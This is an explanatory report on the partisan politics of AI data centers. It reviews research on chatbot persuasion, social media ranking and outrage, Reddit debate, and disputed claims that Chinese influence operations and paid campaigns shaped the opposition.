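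Insults aimed at AI's supporters and critics mostly don't follow party lines. A "doomer" is someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Supporters of rapid development find the word useful, but so do some left-wing critics, who think talk of catastrophe flatters the industry. The people it describes are also politically mixed. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

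The word "Luddite" comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and it now means anyone thought to be afraid of technology. Trump made much the same accusation in his "backwards and poor" post without using the word, though many of the people he described had voted for him.

"Tech oligarch" is more common on the left, where Bernie Sanders uses it to attack concentrated wealth. Populists on the right, including Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, attack many of the same companies for threatening workers and children. Republicans such as Chuck Gray can thus join Democrats in opposing the companies' buildings while giving different reasons. (These comparisons come from prominent examples rather than counts of who uses each word.)

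### What happens when people think a chatbot is on the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether accusations of political bias make AI less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT for three rounds. Each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to change it. The researchers registered their main prediction in advance.

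One group received no warning. Another read that AI models can be biased, with no mention of a political direction. The other two read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed toward the opposing party. One of these two groups also saw, as part of the warning, a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, which included the photograph, it fell by 0.86 points. That warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval, 16% to 40%), and the milder partisan warning reduced it by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

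People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as a sign that the warning had aroused their partisan identities. But people may also reasonably argue with a source after learning that its information is slanted. If loyalty were the whole explanation, the strongest partisans should have reacted most, yet the researchers found no significant difference between them and weaker partisans. Even after the stronger warning, ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect.

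### Conversations that break the pattern

If a party label makes people expect disagreement, meeting someone from the other party who agrees with them might soften their view of that party. Kim, Seckin and colleagues tested this idea in September 2025 on 1,983 Democrats and Republicans (*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 2026). Participants chose a political issue and discussed it with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

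At the start, participants felt an average of 47.5 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other. This gap is the usual measure of affective polarization. Compared with talking to someone from their own party who agreed with them, talking to someone from the other party who agreed narrowed the gap by 5.3 points, mainly by making participants warmer toward the other party. Talking to someone from their own party who disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly by making them cooler toward their own party. Participants' positions on the issue did not change.

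These reductions were gone when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. An opponent who disagreed also seemed to narrow the gap, but that result did not hold when the analysis included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. The researchers had not planned in advance to compare all expected conversations with all unexpected ones, and participants found the unexpected ones less satisfying.

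When a Republican and a Democrat object to the same project at a data center hearing, each hears a political opponent agree with them. Each may then think better of the other's party for a while. One chatbot conversation cannot show whether months of campaigning together would have a more lasting effect.

### Identity against interest

If data centers had become a badge of identity, people should judge them differently from other large buildings. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of facility in their area, using a survey designed by Harvard political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports scores of 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.51 for data centers, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for online retailers'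 warehouses.

Two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That gap shrank by about half once Ansolabehere accounted for expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in the community. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor he measured.

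The result favors interest over identity as an explanation, but "quality of life" is so broad that it may partly restate the answer it is meant to explain. A person who opposes a data center out of party loyalty would probably also say that it would make the area worse to live in. The Salata Institute gives no breakdown by party, so it is unclear whether Democrats and Republicans with the same expectations would have answered differently. The survey also came before most of the 2026 campaign.

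### What would prove that a position has become an identity

A partisan gap in views of data centers doesn't prove that those views have become a badge of group identity, because Democrats and Republicans may have different priorities or information. Researchers could get better evidence by showing people descriptions of strangers whose party and view of data centers varied independently. If Democrats trusted a fellow Democrat less for supporting a data center, and would rather have a Republican who opposed data centers as a neighbor, the position would be working as a badge. Researchers would also need to rule out that people just disliked anyone who might bring a noisy building to their street.

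A version of the skin cream experiment could test how people read evidence. Participants would first state what they already believed. Half would then see a table showing that data centers raised electricity bills, and the other half a table showing that they lowered them. Another test would compare party loyalty with self-interest by offering people a binding guarantee of lower bills and less noise. If they kept to their party's position even when they believed the guarantee, self-interest would be a poor explanation for their views.

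No published study appears to have run these tests on data centers, and nobody has shown that a position on them has become an identity. Some of the indirect evidence suggests that it has not. Supporting a data center hurt candidates of both parties about equally in POLITICO's October poll, and most Trump voters in Trenton, Ohio, seem to have chosen restrictions on an industry that Trump promotes. Heatmap's finding that payments do little to win communities over is harder to interpret. People may refuse money for something they consider wrong, but they also refuse when the offer is too low or they doubt that the developer will pay.

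## How social media amplifies hostile versions of a dispute

People learn which opinions belong to which side partly from what they read online, which is an unrepresentative sample of what the public thinks. Researchers have proposed a chain of causes for this. A small minority of users write most political posts. Hostile posts draw more reactions than calm ones, so platforms that rank posts by engagement show them to more people. Users notice which posts get a response and write more like them. Readers then overestimate how angry and extreme other people are, and so do journalists and politicians who treat the feed as a guide to public opinion. If this holds for data centers, people elsewhere in the country would mainly see the angriest version of a county's argument about water permits.

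Nearly all the evidence comes from other subjects, such as gun control and presidential elections, and some parts of the argument have much better support than others.

### Few authors, many reactions

The Pew Research Center reported in 2019 that a tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets about national politics. Someone with mild doubts about a data center is unlikely to be among the few who post about it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that political posts made up only 6.9% of the median American user's Facebook feed in 2020.

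Researchers disagree about how much hostility helps a post to spread. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and found that each word carrying both a moral judgment and an emotion was associated with about 20% more sharing. These increases compound. Assuming that the words themselves cause the sharing, a post about a data center that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 173 (100 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2) if its author added "shame", "greed" and "betray".

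Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that assumption. They reproduced Brady and colleagues' results from the original data, but in six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19 and the #MeToo movement, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two. In one of those two, the link disappeared after they adjusted for things like the author's number of followers. As a deliberately absurd comparison, they also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. The letter count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and did so better than a simple count of moral-emotional words in five. Since people don't share tweets because of these letters, a correlation in a huge set of tweets can be real without explaining why people share them.

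Brady, Rathje and colleagues responded with a replication on 849,266 messages. They had fixed the analysis in advance, which answers the suspicion that researchers chose whichever method worked. When they pooled the available studies, each moral-emotional word was associated with about 13% more sharing, or 44% for three words rather than 73%. The association doesn't show that the words cause the sharing, since people may use outraged language mainly about events that would have spread anyway.

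The effect also seems to depend on the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language spread widely on Chinese social media when people blamed individuals. The effect was weaker, and sometimes reversed, on questions about how institutions are run. A rezoning dispute is closer to these institutional questions, at least until people start blaming an individual.

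Posts that mention the other party tend to be shared more, which bears more directly on the claim that online argument made data centers partisan. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden examined about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the opposing party or ideology was associated with 67% higher odds of sharing, a much stronger relationship than they found for moral-emotional words. On that evidence, a post that blames "Republicans" or "liberals" for a data center is more likely to be shared than one that blames Amazon. This is again a correlation, though, and the accounts belonged to politicians and media outlets with partisan followings, not to residents complaining about a generator.

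There is also contrary evidence. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. Political posts got more reactions than other posts, but the most hostile political posts got no more reactions than moderate ones.

### What ranking adds

A platform can spread hostility without favoring it. Under engagement ranking, it predicts how likely each user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In April 2023, Twitter published its weights for ten kinds of reaction, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

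Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a calm post about a county's water supply and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply, whether friendly or furious, has a weight of 13.5, so those two reactions give the post a score of 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.0925. An angry post with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.285, about three times as much, even though the user is less likely to like it.

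*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* proposes that Democrats on X reply to posts that clash with their values, and that the ranking then shows them more of the same. This may be why some people's feeds fill up with posts they can't stand. The researchers say they still need to test this explanation with an experiment.

The best direct evidence on ranking comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter ranked highest for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated each tweet without being told which set it came from. Because the second set already reflected whom the users had chosen to follow, any difference between the sets was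 due to the ranking.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary) overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling slightly worse about the other side. Readers said they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

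Milli and colleagues also worked out what users would have seen if the platform had ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. That feed would have been less angry and hostile, almost entirely because it would have left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents would have remained about as common. For example, a Democrat might choose to give up posts calling data center opponents Luddites but keep posts attacking oligarchs.

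Ranking also changes whose posts people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared the platform's ranked and chronological feeds in 2023. Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Someone following a data center dispute in the ranked feed would be more likely to see posts from campaigners and less likely to see the local paper's report on the council meeting.

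### How authors, readers and politicians respond

People who post on social media appear to learn from the reactions they get. William Brady and three colleagues tracked 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). When people received more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet, they expressed more outrage the next day. Twice the usual feedback was associated with a small rise in outrage, of 2% to 3%. In two experiments on a simulated platform, the researchers controlled the feedback and again found that people learned to express outrage when others rewarded it. Users in ideologically extreme networks responded less to feedback, perhaps because outrage was normal there with or without rewards.

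In a 2023 study, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady and other researchers asked people, soon after they tweeted about politics, how outraged they had felt. Readers of the tweets thought the writers were angrier than the writers said they were. In an experiment in the same study, seeing more of these seemingly outraged messages made people believe that the two sides were more hostile to each other. So a person could conclude that the other party is furious about data centers even if most of its voters have barely thought about them.

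Journalists and politicians are exposed to the same distortion. Shannon McGregor interviewed journalists and examined coverage of the 2016 election for *Social media as public opinion* (2019), and found that reporters used social media posts to represent what the public thought, often quoting them like people on the street. In *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (2019), Pablo Barberá and colleagues compared the subjects that members of Congress and the public tweeted about in 2013 and 2014. The members followed the public's attention more often than they led it, and they followed their own supporters most closely. That might help explain why many Republican politicians soured on data centers before most of their voters did, but nobody has measured how much of the politicians' information came from social media feeds.

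### What Reddit users wrote about data centers

The most detailed study of online argument about data centers covers Reddit, a site made up of many forums where users vote posts up or down. For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) searched the site for terms such as "data center" and "server farms". After removing irrelevant posts and those without comments, they had 798 posts and 102,328 comments. The posts span more than a decade, ending in January 2026, and about four in five date from 2025 or later.

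Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds agreed on rules and labeled 300 posts by hand. The researchers tested four language models against these labels and used the best one, DeepSeek v3.1, to label every post. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers scored 0.786 with each other and the model averaged 0.656 with them.

The model classified 246 posts as opposing data centers, 96 as favoring them and 456 as neither. (The paper's tables count three fewer opposing posts.) Opposing posts outnumbered favorable ones 2.6 to 1 but drew 8.5 times as many comments (43,946 to 5,154). They averaged about 180 comments each, compared with 54 for favorable posts. Users mostly paid less attention to favorable posts and didn't vote them down significantly more often.

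The researchers then used software to group the opposing posts by argument. Five posts fitted none of the groups.

| Argument | Share of opposing posts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Water and power are scarce | 42.8% | A campus would use nearly five times as much power as the rest of its city |
| Approval is secretive or unfair | 34.2% | A Canadian province courts a data center while warning of power shortages |
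| Construction should stop | 12.8% | Bernie Sanders calls for a national pause |
| Companies profit and residents pay | 8.2% | Residents will bear much of the operating cost for years |

The most common arguments did not attract the most attention. Seven posts that mentioned Sanders by name collected almost 60,000 upvotes and comments, or about 8,600 each. Technical points about power plants and cooling received less attention and appeared mostly in the comments. The phrase "closed loop", which describes a cooling system that reuses its water, appeared in 382 comments that averaged about 17 upvotes each. A politician who looked only at the top posts would learn that people wanted a pause but miss most of their reasons.

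Koyama and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that posts with emotional or provocative political framing attracted the most engagement. They counted phrases rather than measuring hostility, and some of the most popular stories weren't clearly hostile. One had a fairly neutral headline saying that Sanders wants a pause, and another raised a concern about resources, because a Wyoming data center would use five times as much power as the state's residents. The totals are also raw counts, so a post in a huge national forum can easily get more engagement than one in a town's forum, whatever its tone.

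The ratio of 2.6 to 1 is rough as well. The labeling rules counted any post that raised a concern about resources, costs or health as opposition, so a resident who would welcome a data center if it used recycled water could be counted as an opponent. The researchers could group only 12 of the 96 favorable posts by theme, because the rest didn't fit a theme or seemed mislabeled. Those 12 include tips for stock investors and a post by someone heating a home with small computers in a shed. The groups of opposing arguments may also partly reflect the labeling rules, because the software sorted the model's explanations for its labels instead of the posts themselves.

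Reddit's users aren't typical of the people who live where companies build data centers, and the posts end before most of the 2026 campaign. The data also didn't include anyone's party. The study is good evidence that opposition was louder than support on Reddit, but it can't show whether Democrats and Republicans were becoming more divided.

### Do feeds change opinions?

A hostile feed could annoy people without changing their minds. In 2020, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested this by showing consenting users posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on both platforms, and those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. After three months, neither their positions on issues nor their feelings about the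 other party had changed significantly.

In a Facebook experiment with 23,377 users, Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2%. They found no measurable change in affective polarization or seven other attitudes. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that removing all reshared posts for about three months did not change polarization either. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the same result for removing political advertisements for six weeks.

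In a study later published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure to hostile political posts on X. In the summer of 2024, participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as the pages loaded. A language model identified political posts with at least four of eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

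People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on the feeling thermometer, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were barely statistically significant. While scrolling, the first group also reported less anger and the second group more, by about 5 points out of 100 each. The change in emotions was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

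In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved toward conservative positions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarization.

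*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of alternative ways to rank posts. It ran for six months around the 2024 election and covered Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers gave 9,386 people either the normal ranking or one of five replacements. One replacement moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added posts from reliable news outlets. Together, the five narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, about 3% of the gap that Kim and colleagues measured at the start of their chatbot experiment. People spent slightly more time on X under the new rankings, which suggests that a platform can make its feed less hostile without losing its audience, but they spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and reported somewhat worse experiences overall.

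### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because nearly all of them are compatible with small effects. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. It would probably have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found on their index of affective polarization.

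The experiments also changed different things. A like-minded friend mostly posts about children and holidays, so hiding that friend's posts removes little hostility. The chronological feed tested by Guess and colleagues reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy material, and the two changes may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts and little else. They had also recruited people who saw a lot of political content. It made up almost a third of the posts in their feeds, over four times the share for the median Facebook user in 2020.

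People in the control groups may have seen a milder feed than usual, because Meta made dozens of emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak effects of switching a ranking off. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed, so removing the ranking later doesn't restore their earlier feed. Users who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

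All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. People still had the same reasons to write angry posts, and journalists and politicians still saw the same arguments. If ranking affects disputes mainly because people learn from it what to post, or because politicians misjudge from it what voters want, these experiments would largely miss the effect. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect than theirs did, although they could not test this.

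Most of the experiments focused on affective polarization, or dislike of the other party, rather than on opinions about particular issues. The X experiment suggests that a feed can change those opinions without changing that dislike. Opinions on current issues shifted, apparently mostly among Republicans and independents, while dislike of the other party stayed the same. A similar shift could widen the partisan gap on data centers if conservative activists promoted the centers, or narrow it if they attacked them, as Chuck Gray did in Wyoming.

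## Fake accounts, paid messages and the charge of foreign influence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and X both announced that they had caught accounts, probably run from China, posting angry criticism of data centers. Some politicians and developers went further and blamed the Chinese government for the opposition itself.

People use "influence" to describe four activities that differ in who funds them and what is concealed. In covert foreign operations, people working for another state post through fake accounts that hide who runs them. State media, such as China's CGTN and Russia's RT, publish under their own names. Content farms earn advertising money by posting whatever attracts clicks, and may have no political aim. Domestic campaigns are run by American companies and advocacy groups, only some of which name their donors.

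### What investigators found

The best-documented covert operation is one OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon". According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and comic strips in English, which accounts posing as ordinary Americans posted on X. Much of the material concerned PJM's capacity auctions, and the accounts often linked to genuine news stories. The claim that data centers were adding to the cost of these auctions was broadly true, but the accounts concealed who was making it.

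In a work report they gave ChatGPT to edit, the operators discussed larger plans, including building lifelike Facebook personas, buying advertisements and keeping backup accounts. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. FDD's *Covert Chinese Networks Fearmonger About Data Centers* (2026), from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, stresses OpenAI's warning that Beijing is testing arguments against American AI infrastructure.

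In late August, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 fake accounts under common control. Of these, 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy policy, according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. X did not disclose how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing.

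Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report, so the two companies were at least partly describing the same operation. Linvill's search was limited to one hashtag, and 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200. Still, X's announcement drew 3.2 million views, so it probably reached far more people than the posts did.

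The research firm Graphika linked 119 accounts on 10 platforms to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-affiliated operation, according to Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). The accounts posted AI-generated messages and images about AI, data centers and technological competition with China. OpenAI or X may have found some of the same accounts.

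Spamouflage's later activity suggests that a future campaign might start with a bigger audience. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published days before the midterms, describes accounts that posed as US voters and posted on both sides of politics. Most of the engagement with their posts came from other accounts in the network, but the operators had also gained control of an established account with more than 200,000 followers.

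Coverage in state media is easier to count. Alethea, a company that monitors online threats for clients, found roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets between January and June, or about four a day across the three countries. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) describes the 700 as hostile in one passage but only as mentions in another, so the number of hostile mentions may be lower.

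Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reviewed Alethea's examples and concluded that nearly all of them translated, reposted or rewrote the work of American journalists and researchers, often for readers outside the United States. For instance, apparently pro-Russian accounts reposted thermal images of data centers that the American broadcaster PBS had aired. Alethea does not dispute this description. The plainest fabrications Alethea found concerned a data center in Armenia, where a Russian operation called Storm-1516 invented a warning of a magnitude 7.4 earthquake and published it on a fake TechCrunch website.

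Content farms may have reached more Americans than the covert operations did. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that "Indiana Life", a Facebook page based in Bangladesh with 44,000 followers, repeatedly warns that data centers will harm the state. Alethea found similar groups with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana". Dina Sadek, an analyst at Graphika, says in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that such pages may exist only "for monetization purposes". If so, their owners chose data centers because Americans were already reacting to the subject, and engagement ranking then showed the posts to more people. It is unclear how many of Indiana Life's followers are real people or live in Indiana.

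It can be hard to tell from outside whether an account is run for propaganda or profit. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 accounts and channels that use AI-generated commentators or faked versions of real ones to discuss world affairs. Pro-China commentary recurs in the videos, but the researchers could not identify the operators and thought some of them might be motivated by money.

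### The claim that China drives the opposition

The most detailed case for foreign backing is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Its author, Sam Lyman, was chief speechwriter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and earlier worked for Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. Lyman identifies three sources of influence: foreign state media, a network of American nonprofits that depend on the Shanghai-based American Neville Roy Singham, and foundations with money from European billionaires.

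Singham's network is the most direct connection to China. Lyman cites reports that Singham put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, and that groups in the network supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar organization that campaigns against data centers. Congressional committees are investigating the network's ties to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), but prosecutors have not charged any of its organizations with failing to register as foreign agents. Much of the network's material Lyman quotes is about American limits on chip exports, not data centers.

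The Bitcoin Policy Institute's follow-up, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, lists 21 campaigns that the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party, has run against data centers in 14 states. Even if Beijing had directed all 21, they would be a small part of a movement that had more than 800 local groups by June.

The link between the European foundations and Beijing is much weaker. Lyman notes that one of them, the Oak Foundation, has funded environmental work connected with China's overseas construction program, but gives no evidence that China influenced its grants to American groups. Lyman also considers it significant that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill came 107 days after more than 230 organizations wrote to demand a national moratorium. The timing may well reflect coordination, but American advocacy groups routinely work with sympathetic members of Congress.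 Lyman leaves open whether the three sources of influence coordinate.

Politicians and developers soon took up the institute's work. WIRED reports that Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee referred to it in a letter to the White House and the FBI, and that the investor Kevin O'Leary used one of its graphics in a video, so some accusations that look independent share a source. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, the committee's letter asked for a briefing and cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That figure measures the opposition's effect, regardless of who was behind it. Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum went further and told an audience that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced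 dark money".

O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in the Stratos data center planned for Box Elder County, Utah, made the most specific accusation. He said on Fox News that his staff had examined IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and found "two cells inside of Utah". He named a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a consultancy, Elevate Strategies.

Both organizations rejected the charge in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR article published by Michigan Public. Gabi Finlayson, a senior partner at Elevate, said that nobody paid the firm to make its posts. Elizabeth Hutchings of the Alliance recalled O'Leary claiming that the CCP had funneled in millions of dollars. The group's tax documents for 2024 show revenue of around $200,000, similar to other years in the past decade. Those documents cannot rule out a payment in 2026, but O'Leary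 later said he had "no evidence" for his statements, Richards reports. He now faces a defamation lawsuit.

Researchers who track influence operations have found little support for the broader claim of foreign influence. In June, Sadek said that Graphika's research showed Americans leading the online campaign against data centers. Linvill told NPR that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers. Linvill could not rule out that China was secretly paying American influencers, but saw no need for it to do so when so many real people already objected.

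Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, has a different reservation. He told The Next Web that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. OpenAI needs the centers, and so do the companies of Elon Musk, who owns X. That is a good reason for outside researchers to want X's data, but a weaker reason to doubt OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed, because a company looking for someone to blame would have preferred to report that the campaign had worked.

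### From posting to causing

Foreign accounts did post against data centers, but nobody has shown that many Americans saw the posts, that the posts turned some of them against data centers, or that there were enough of these people to explain much of the opposition. Concluding that the accounts caused the opposition would require showing all three.

Most of the evidence suggests that foreign influence campaigns reach few people. Linvill found no audience for the Chinese posts, and such failures are common. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* describes six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms and that she helped analyze at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333, or 84%, got no likes. But one tweet drew more than 31,000 reactions, so an operation can occasionally succeed even if most of its posts fail.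 Content farms and state media have larger audiences, but it isn't known how many people in those audiences are American voters.

There is no direct evidence on whether these messages persuaded anyone. Alethea warned that foreign activity could lead to "stalled permits" and "radicalized opposition", but it told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds for weeks or months usually found small effects or none, so a handful of posts is unlikely to have much effect.

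The history of the dispute also fits the theory poorly. Peculiar, Missouri, rejected a data center in 2024, well before the Chinese posts that Linvill found. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between early 2026 and the summer, equivalent to more than 25 million adults. When asked on Fox News whether China was behind the concerns that had led him to restrict data centers, Texas Governor Greg Abbott said he had acted after listening to constituents.

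Some who suspect China argue mainly from motive. If China is racing to dominate AI, O'Leary asked in an interview quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*, "why wouldn't they want to slow American infrastructure down?" China may want that, and the motive justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show how much of the opposition would disappear without foreign accounts.

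### The accusation as an inflammatory frame

After X's announcement, Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, told Deseret News, "It's not just 200; it's probably 200,000." X had estimated that the whole bot farm had 200,000 accounts, but had linked only 200 of them to the debate about AI and energy. DiResta complains that politicians have also substituted the larger number for the smaller one, which makes the threat look a thousand times bigger.

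Accusing residents of serving China combines outrage, threat and blame. A resident who could have argued from the contract that a tax break is too generous must also try to prove that they never took Chinese money.

Reporters could check O'Leary's accusation because he named organizations. The fund manager Gavin Baker was less specific on the podcast *All-In*, saying it was "starting to feel or seem like there might be a CCP-funded campaign." Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA compared the charge to older complaints about "outside agitators". DiResta sees a parallel on the left, where some people dismissed real disagreement as the work of "Russian bots" after 2016.

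Politicians in both parties have connected opposition to data centers with China. Lyman quotes two Democratic senators who criticized the proposed national moratorium. Mark Warner called it "idiocy" that would help China, and John Fetterman called it "China First". Their criticism of the bill's likely effects is milder than an accusation that its supporters took foreign money. Trump made the argument partisan when he wrote that "Radical Left Dumocrats" must not be allowed to lose data centers to China.

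No published experiment seems to have tested how residents react to such accusations. In Utah, the accusations did not save the original plan for Stratos. O'Leary agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its size after the state senate president raised concerns, and Deseret News reports that voters' anger over the project contributed to the senate president's defeat in June. Alliance for a Better Utah used a hammer and sickle to mock the charge in a fundraising video. Even Stewart, who believes China is waging a campaign, warned against telling a community that "you guys have all been duped by China".

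### Who pays for the American campaigns

Supporters of the AI industry fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but must disclose its donors). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group raised at least $50 million from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

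Its offshoot, Build American AI, began in 2025 with plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) calls it a "dark money group" because it is a type of nonprofit that need not name its donors publicly. In August 2026 it announced a campaign to defend data centers through advertising, public education and local organizing, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group had about $50 million in cash.

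Build American AI has also presented a mailing list as evidence of grassroots support, although it built the list mostly through paid advertisements, according to Transformer. A secret campaign connected to the group reportedly paid social media influencers to promote American AI and to warn that China's progress threatened jobs, privacy and national security, according to a WIRED investigation summarized in IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Some of the alarm about China that Americans see online may therefore be paid advocacy too.

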